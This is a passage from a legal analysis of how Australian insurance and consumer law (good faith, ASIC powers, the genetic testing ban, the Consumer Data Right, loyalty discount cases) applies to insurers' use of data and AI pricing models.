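Bednarz and Manwaring would deal with such cases through the duty of utmost good faith, which section 13 of the Act makes a term of insurance contracts. Both parties must act honestly, fairly and with regard to the other's interests, though neither has to put the other's interests first. They argue that an insurer that analyses a customer's data should at least disclose what it found and how this might affect a claim. They say that an insurer that relied on the data to set the price should be treated as having the same knowledge when the customer claims. They also argue that an insurer may be acting capriciously, and so in breach of the duty, if it knowingly uses a model that nobody can explain and makes no effort to control bias.

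The decision in *Kelly v New Zealand Insurance* (1996) is an obstacle to the argument for disclosure. An insurer had a loss adjuster's report showing that a customer's house contained several expensive items. It accepted an increased premium without explaining what would happen if the customer did not provide a list. He refused to provide one, possibly because he feared the tax authorities would learn what he owned. The court found no breach of good faith, since only he knew exactly what was in the house and what the contents were worth in total.

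Bednarz and Manwaring admit that their proposal goes against *Kelly*, and argue that the new technology justifies a higher standard. They may be conceding too much, because a court could distinguish *Kelly* on the ground that an insurer with an itemised purchase history knows far more than the insurer in that case did. In a 2021 case between ASIC and TAL, Chief Justice Allsop of the Federal Court also warned against turning the facts of one good-faith case into a rule for others. But many inferences closely resemble the information the insurer had in *Kelly*. A model's conclusion that a household probably owns expensive jewellery is at least as vague as the adjuster's report in that case.

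Even a customer who proves that an insurer breached its duty of good faith may have no useful remedy. Avoiding the policy and recovering the premium, as in *Carter v Boehm*, does not help someone who wants the insurer to pay a claim. A policyholder can seek damages for breach of the good-faith term, including for what the insurer did before the contract began, but a rejected applicant has no contract and so no term to enforce. This is a serious gap in the argument about capricious models, because outright refusal of cover is one of the worst things such a model can cause. Bednarz and Manwaring also expect customers who represent themselves before the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which handles disputes with financial firms, to struggle to argue such an uncertain duty.

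### Allianz v Delor Vue

The High Court limited the duty in December 2022, a year after Bednarz and Manwaring's article. Delor Vue, the body corporate of an apartment complex in Queensland, had not told its insurer, Allianz, about serious defects in the buildings. Cyclone Debbie damaged the complex in March 2017 and exposed the defects. In May, Allianz said by email that it would honour the claim despite the non-disclosure. A year later, during a dispute about repairs and costs, Allianz proposed a settlement and said that if Delor Vue refused, it would rely on the non-disclosure. Delor Vue refused, and Allianz denied the claim.

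In *Allianz Australia Insurance Ltd v Delor Vue Apartments CTS 39788* (2022), a majority of the High Court of Australia found for Allianz. According to the court's summary of the judgment, insurers have no obligation to act decently and fairly that is independent of their contractual obligations. Justice Gageler dissented and called Allianz's change of position "unreasonable, indeed capricious", as AILA's *High Court overturns cyclone indemnity decision* reports.

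Jackman (2024), in *Limits on the Duty of Utmost Good Faith*, criticises the majority's reasoning. Jackman, now a Federal Court judge, had been Delor Vue's barrister and declares that interest. The nine judges who considered good faith in the case across three courts split five to four. Jackman reads the majority as now requiring a customer to identify a particular duty that follows from good faith and is coherent with existing legal doctrines. Jackman objects that section 12 of the Act expressly prevents any other law from limiting the duty of good faith.

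The decision makes it harder to establish that insurers have a general duty to disclose what they find in data. A customer would have to persuade a court to recognise this duty, and the insurer could reply that the Act already sets out what each side must disclose. Bednarz and Manwaring's argument about claims is stronger, because the majority accepted that insurers must exercise their existing rights and powers consistently with commercial standards of decency and fairness. An insurer that relies on section 28 to reduce a claim is exercising such a power. If the insurer already knew the true facts when it set the price, the customer may not need to rely on good faith, since the insurer would have made the same contract anyway. The argument that using an opaque model is itself capricious looks weakest, because an insurer considering a new application has no contract with the applicant and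 so no contractual power to exercise unfairly.

Jackman also considers an insurer that avoids a policy for an irrational reason but discovers a valid one before the court hearing. Contract law generally lets the insurer rely on the later reason. Jackman would regard the original decision as a breach of good faith, but thinks the majority's reasoning suggests otherwise. An insurer with years of a customer's browsing and shopping records would have a good chance of finding a valid second reason.

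### ASIC's powers

ASIC can seek civil penalties from an insurer that breaches the duty of utmost good faith, under a 2019 provision. It can also suspend or cancel the insurer's licence, and sue on behalf of customers harmed by the breach if it considers this to be in the public interest. These powers matter because few customers could afford to investigate a model themselves. But the penalty provision covers a failure by a "party to a contract of insurance", so ASIC may face the same difficulty as a rejected applicant.

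Insurers must also report their own significant breaches to ASIC. Bednarz and Manwaring consider that this duty requires insurers to understand their models well enough to notice bias. That is reasonable, but an insurer that does not understand its model may not notice a breach it should report.

In a 2023 case against Zurich, ASIC argued that insurers should give customers a chance to answer adverse material before avoiding a policy for fraud. This would help someone whose purchases had caused a model to produce a wrong result. But ASIC relied heavily on cases about total and permanent disability insurance, where the right to payment can depend on whether the insurer is satisfied that the customer is disabled. Jackman, who decided the case, cautioned against applying statements from those cases to insurance in general.

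### The ban on genetic test results

Australia now has a practical example of a limit on the data insurers may use. In 2021, Bednarz and Manwaring cited genetic tests as a case where insurers' access to too much information harmed customers. Studies had found life insurers breaching their industry's guidelines, for instance by ignoring treatment that reduced a customer's genetic risk. People became reluctant to take tests or join medical research in case this left them without insurance. The industry introduced a moratorium in 2019, but insurers could still ask for test results when cover exceeded certain amounts, such as $500,000 payable on death. In 2023, a Monash University report found the moratorium inadequate.

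Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains that life insurers may not solicit or use protected genetic information for underwriting, under a statutory ban that Parliament passed in April 2026 and that took effect on 8 October. Protected information includes test results and the fact that someone, or a genetic relative, has taken or intends to take a test. An insurer cannot avoid the ban by outsourcing its underwriting or by requesting complete medical records that may contain the results. A customer who does not mention a test does not breach the duty to avoid misrepresentation, so the insurer cannot refuse a later claim for that reason.

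The ban applies whether or not the information affected the underwriting result. This avoids much of the opacity problem, because ASIC has to show only that the insurer solicited or used the information, not how a model weighed a genetic test. ASIC enforces the ban, with penalties of up to $1.65 million, and AFCA hears complaints, according to Cueto (2026) in *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*.

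The ban has exceptions. Customers can volunteer a result and consent in writing to its use, if this does not disadvantage them. Insurers can still consider a disease that a doctor has diagnosed in the customer or a genetic relative. The ban does not cover other kinds of insurance, but the Australian Human Rights Commission promises in *New protections end genetic discrimination in life insurance* to keep pushing for fair treatment across all of them.

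Extrinsic data would be harder to regulate in this way. Genetic testing is a recognisable procedure, yet the new law came 23 years after the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended safeguards. The law's definition also depends on testing, so the ban would probably not apply if a model estimated someone's risk of a hereditary disease from the family's shopping, without any information about a test.

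## Personalised prices, manipulation and exclusion

The ban on genetic test results limits what information a life insurer may use to estimate risk. But a premium also includes a profit margin, which a firm can vary between customers. In risk-based pricing, a firm charges customers according to what it expects them to cost, while in margin optimisation it varies the profit earned on each customer according to how likely that customer is to accept a higher price.

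### Two customers with the same risk

Suppose an insurer expects Maria and Ruth to cost it $800 each next year. Maria compares quotes every year, and the insurer's model estimates an 80% chance that she will renew at $850 but only a 10% chance at $1,000. Ruth has renewed for nine years without complaint, and the model estimates her chances at 98% and 95%. The insurer can expect a profit of $40 from Maria at the lower price ($50 times 80%) and $20 at the higher one, so it offers her $850. It can expect $49 or $190 from Ruth, so it charges her $1,000. Ruth pays $150 more than Maria for the same cover, although their risk is the same.

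Firms doing this look at a customer's price sensitivity as well as the cost of serving her. Bednarz and Manwaring write that they look at price sensitivity instead of cost, but Ruth's premium still starts from $800. Each woman sees only the total, so neither can tell how much of it reflects risk.

Bednarz and Manwaring suggest that a model could infer willingness to pay from how people behave on a firm's website or app, how long they spend reading the terms and conditions, and which sites they visited beforehand. Someone who has just come from a competitor's site, for example, has presumably seen another price. ASIC's *Second Further Amended Concise Statement* (2025), a pleading in a major Australian case against two insurers in the IAG group, alleges that their models used more ordinary information, predicting renewals partly from how long customers had held their policies and how many other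 policies they had. Insurers already hold this information, so restricting external data would do little to prevent margin optimisation.

Bednarz and Manwaring draw their evidence of margin optimisation from reviews of insurers in the European Union, Britain and the United States. In one of these, a 2019 interim report on home and motor insurance, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority estimated that six million policyholders were paying high prices, and that together they would have saved about £1.2 billion a year by paying the average for their risk. Insurers attracted new customers with low prices, then raised the price at successive renewals for those who seemed unlikely to leave. Margin optimisation is therefore one of the best-documented harms in the chapter, but it doesn't require AI, because an insurer could get much of the same effect by adding 5% a year to the premium of everyone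 who stays.

Since January 2022, British insurers have had to offer renewing home and motor customers a price no higher than they would offer an equivalent new customer. The FCA forecast savings of £4.2 billion over ten years. A regulator can check compliance by comparing two prices, without understanding the model that produced them. Under such a rule, Ruth would pay no more than a new customer with the same house. But the rule does not by itself stop an insurer from charging more to new customers who seem unlikely to shop around, as long as it treats renewing customers no worse.

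### Manipulation beyond price

Bednarz and Manwaring treat margin optimisation as a form of digital consumer manipulation, a concept they take from a 2018 article by Manwaring. The concept covers much more than pricing. A firm might exploit someone's biases or emotions to sell her a product, obtain more of her data, or get her to recommend the brand.

Margin optimisation does not fit this description well. The insurer profits from Ruth's habit of renewing, but it did not create the habit and does not need to influence her. A clearer example, also invented, is a lending app that detects that a user borrows impulsively after losing a bet and sends her an offer at midnight, just after a loss. The offer could be entirely truthful and carry the same interest rate everyone gets.

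Bednarz and Manwaring name no bank or insurer that has manipulated customers in this way, so such manipulation remains a possibility, whereas regulators have documented margin optimisation. Manipulation would also be harder to regulate, because neither a rule about renewal prices nor a ban on misleading statements would affect the midnight offer. It may therefore be the harm that most needs new law, although there is the least evidence for it.

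### Pricing out high-risk customers

Risk-based pricing can harm people even if the firm earns the same margin on every customer. Suppose an insurer covers 100 homeowners and expects 90 of them to cost $500 each and the other 10 $2,500 each. If it cannot tell them apart, it must charge everyone $700 to cover its claims. If it uses a model to identify the 10 and prices by risk, they each pay $1,800 more and the other 90 each save $200.

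The case for doing this is fairly strong. Most of these customers gain, and an insurer that kept charging $700 would probably lose the 90 to a competitor and have to charge the rest $2,500 anyway. Finer pricing can also reward careful behaviour. For example, a driver with a tracker may brake more gently to earn a discount. But this works only if customers know what the insurer is measuring and can change it, as a homeowner can with blocked gutters but not with a house's location on a flood plain.

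Bednarz and Manwaring worry that, where insurance is voluntary, firms will cover only people who present a very low risk and exclude those who may need cover most. This probably overstates how often insurers would refuse people outright, since a high-risk customer is still worth insuring at a premium of $2,500. It is more likely that she could not afford the premium. She would be uninsured either way, but a law that only stopped insurers from refusing customers would not help her if the problem was the price.

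They expect something similar with loans, where the people who most need money are the least likely to get it. Lenders are more likely to refuse struggling borrowers than to charge them more, because a higher interest rate makes default more likely. Refusal can also protect the borrower, and Bednarz and Manwaring acknowledge that wider access has to be balanced against responsible lending rules. An opaque model makes it hard to tell whether a refusal prevented a bad debt or shut out someone who would have repaid.

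### When optional sharing stops being optional

Australia's Consumer Data Right, introduced in 2019, lets consumers have data held by one firm, such as a bank, sent to another. By 2023 it covered banking and energy, with non-bank lending to follow, according to Bednarz, Weatherall and Dolman (2023) in *Consumer data right, insurance contracts and how much choice there really is*. They argue that although sharing is meant to be the consumer's choice, the scheme could in effect oblige people to share, and could lead to unfair prices for some.

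By law, an insurer needs accreditation before it can receive the data, and the customer's consent must be voluntary, specific, time-limited and easy to withdraw. The insurer may collect only what it reasonably needs, but Bednarz, Dolman and Weatherall (2022) point out in *Submission on the Statutory Review of the Consumer Data Right* that it is unclear whether an insurer "reasonably needs" years of bank transactions merely because they help it estimate risk. The transactions can also mislead the insurer, since someone who seems to spend heavily on hospital treatment may be paying her mother's bills.

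The submission uses a simplified insurance market to show how bank data can affect prices. Half the customers are high-risk and cost $120 each in claims, and the other half are low-risk and cost $80 each. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges everyone $100, if expenses and profit are ignored. Bank data then become available that let the insurer distinguish high-risk from low-risk customers perfectly. Five per cent of people have no such data, for instance because they recently migrated or fled domestic violence. Another 10 per cent have data but lack the skills or access to share them. Both groups are half high-risk and half low-risk.

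Low-risk customers who can share their data do so and pay $80. High-risk customers have no reason to share, and anyone who does so by mistake can ask for a new quote without the data. Out of every 100 customers, all 50 high-risk customers and the 7.5 low-risk ones who cannot share make up the 57.5 who share nothing. They are each charged the group's average cost, which is (50 × $120 + 7.5 × $80) ÷ 57.5, or $114.78.

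| Customers | Share of market | Expected claims | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, share data | 42.5% | $80 | $100 | $80 |
| Low-risk, cannot share | 7.5% | $80 | $100 | $114.78 |
| High-risk | 50% | $120 | $100 | $114.78 |

A low-risk customer who cannot share her bank records now pays $14.78 more than before and $34.78 more than she costs. One who could share them but wants to keep them private would pay the same surcharge. High-risk customers still pay $5.22 less than they cost, and the low-risk customers who cannot share make up the difference.

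Better digital access would help some people, but the fewer low-risk people were still unable to share their data, the more each of them would pay. If only 5% of customers were unable to share, instead of 15%, the same calculation gives a price of $118.10 for everyone without data.

Making sharing compulsory does not solve the problem either if some people have no data. Exempting them would let high-risk customers pretend to have none, while refusing everyone who did not share would exclude the people the exemption was meant to protect. The unfairness disappears only if everyone has data and must share them, which makes the request much like an ordinary question on an application form.

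The example makes some strong assumptions. Real data would misclassify some people, and a real insurer could use the application form to identify some of the low-risk customers who share nothing, which would reduce their surcharge. But as long as the insurer learns something from the bank data that it can't learn from the form, low-risk people who cannot share their data would probably still pay more than those who can.

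Insurance law adds to the pressure to share data. A customer who declines to share and then makes a mistake on the form may have to show that she took reasonable care, and an insurer could argue that sharing would have been more careful. Reforms passed in 2020 also repealed a rule requiring insurers to ask specific questions for some policies, such as car and travel insurance. The government thought insurers would still avoid very broad questions, because the law holds customers to a lower standard when they answer them, but that reasoning doesn't work for data requests, since a customer can hand over her entire bank history with one click.

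Bednarz and colleagues suggest splitting the test of what data a firm reasonably needs according to how the data will be used. Firms could readily obtain data for services that cannot exist without them, such as comparing deals. Where the data only personalise a product, as in insurance pricing, the rules would give more weight to fairness between customers before allowing their use. Dolman, one of the co-authors, was then an executive in charge of data and algorithmic analytics at the insurer IAG, though he and his co-authors wrote in their personal capacities.

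### The duties of financial firms

Chapter 7 of the Corporations Act requires licensed firms to do all things necessary to provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". Since March 2019, firms that fail to do so have faced civil penalties. Courts generally read the three words together, so a firm must, for example, be efficient with regard to honesty and fairness. Unlike utmost good faith, which concerns a firm's treatment of a particular customer, this duty concerns the firm's conduct as a whole. It may therefore be more useful when an insurer's model rejects applicants who never had a contract.

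Bednarz and colleagues doubt that a duty to act fairly would help the customers in their market example. The duty allows a firm to pursue its own interests if it also considers the customer's, and courts look more at the firm's process than at the outcome. An insurer that sets prices on sound actuarial grounds and misleads nobody would probably comply. Besides, no single firm causes the result. If a new competitor attracts the low-risk customers who share their data, an insurer that collects no bank data must still raise its prices for the people who remain.

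Firms must also avoid misleading, deceptive or unconscionable conduct. Unconscionable conduct is, roughly, behaviour so harsh or exploitative that it offends good conscience. In their 2021 article in the *Australian Journal of Corporate Law*, Bednarz and Manwaring examine whether these prohibitions, together with the general duty and the product design rules, can deal with insurers' use of AI. The prohibitions may not be enough to deal with margin optimisation, for example. Ruth's insurer has told her nothing false, and charging a loyal customer $150 extra is probably far from unconscionable.

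The product design rules, which took effect in October 2021, require a firm to describe the target market for which a product is suitable and take reasonable steps to keep sales within it. This could stop an insurer from selling cover to people who could never claim on it. But Bednarz argued in a 2022 article that the rules may also encourage firms to profile consumers. A firm that must show its product reached the right people has a reason to find out more about them, and it could use the same profiles to set margins or turn people away. The incentive is limited, because a target market is a class of customers that a firm can often define broadly.

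In October 2024, the Australian government announced a general ban on unfair trading practices, which could cover manipulation that doesn't mislead anyone. Whether it would protect customers of banks and insurers depends on which statute Parliament puts it in. Australia's general consumer law largely leaves financial services to a separate statute, the ASIC Act, which contains parallel rules, so a ban written only into the general law would not cover most financial services.

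### Loyalty discounts in court

The courts have dealt with automated pricing mainly in cases about broken promises of discounts. In June 2023 the Federal Court ordered Insurance Australia Limited (IAL), a subsidiary of IAG, to pay $40 million, then the largest penalty against an insurer under these consumer protection laws. IAL had misled more than 600,000 customers of its NRMA brand by promising them discounts they did not receive in full (ASIC, *IAL penalised $40 million over pricing discount failures*, 2023).

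The New Daily (2023) attributed the failure to a pricing algorithm. When ASIC (2021) began the case, it alleged that IAL had raised some customers' premiums before applying their discounts so that the final price would not fall below a certain level. Suppose a customer's premium is $1,000, her discount is 20% and the minimum is $900. She should pay $800. If the insurer first raises the premium to $1,125, she pays $900, and her renewal notice still shows 20% off.

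The second case comes closer to margin optimisation. ASIC (2023) sued IAL and another IAG subsidiary, Insurance Manufacturers of Australia, over more than a million home insurance renewals under the SGIO, SGIC and RACV brands. The insurers advertised discounts for loyal customers. They also used an algorithm to predict how likely each customer was to renew at different prices, so that they could give smaller increases to those more likely to leave. ASIC alleges that some loyal customers received, or may have received, larger increases before their discount was applied.

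In its pleading, ASIC also alleges that neither insurer knew whether, or how much, the factors linked to the discounts affected individual premiums. ASIC relies on this because, under the ASIC Act, a firm that makes a statement about the future without reasonable grounds is taken to have misled people. ASIC could therefore succeed on this point without proving how the model affected any particular customer. It also argues that the insurers unreasonably failed to check whether the model cancelled out the discounts, and so did not act efficiently, honestly and fairly.

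This is a promising way around opacity, because a firm that makes promises about its prices would have to understand its model well enough to keep them, but it works only if the firm makes such promises. An insurer that advertised no loyalty discount could use the same model without making the statements ASIC complains about. If ASIC wins, margin optimisation would not necessarily become unlawful, and insurers might respond by promising customers less.

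A firm can also lawfully keep an analysis of its pricing out of court, as IAG did in this case. ASIC had asked for reports on how IAG's renewal pricing affected premiums and loyalty discounts. One was a technical paper that an outside actuary wrote in June 2020. IAG let ASIC see it under a confidentiality agreement but claimed legal professional privilege, which protects communications made mainly to obtain legal advice. Justice Rofe (2026) upheld the claim in February in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited*, so ASIC could not use the paper at trial.

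The hearing on liability ended on 1 May 2026. Justice Anderson reserved judgment and had not ruled by the end of August, so it is still undecided whether failing to check a pricing model breaches the duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly. Customers are also suing in a class action before the Supreme Court of Victoria. The *Consolidated Statement of Claim* (2025) covers people who renewed SGIO or SGIC home policies between May 2018 and May 2024.

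The problem extends well beyond IAG. By the time ASIC brought the second case, general insurers were repaying over 5.6 million consumers more than $815 million, an average of about $145 each, for pricing failures reported since 2018. The Federal Court fined another insurer, RACQ, $10 million in November 2023 over its statements about discounts. ASIC (2026) has since sued Auto & General over discounts advertised for Budget Direct insurance.
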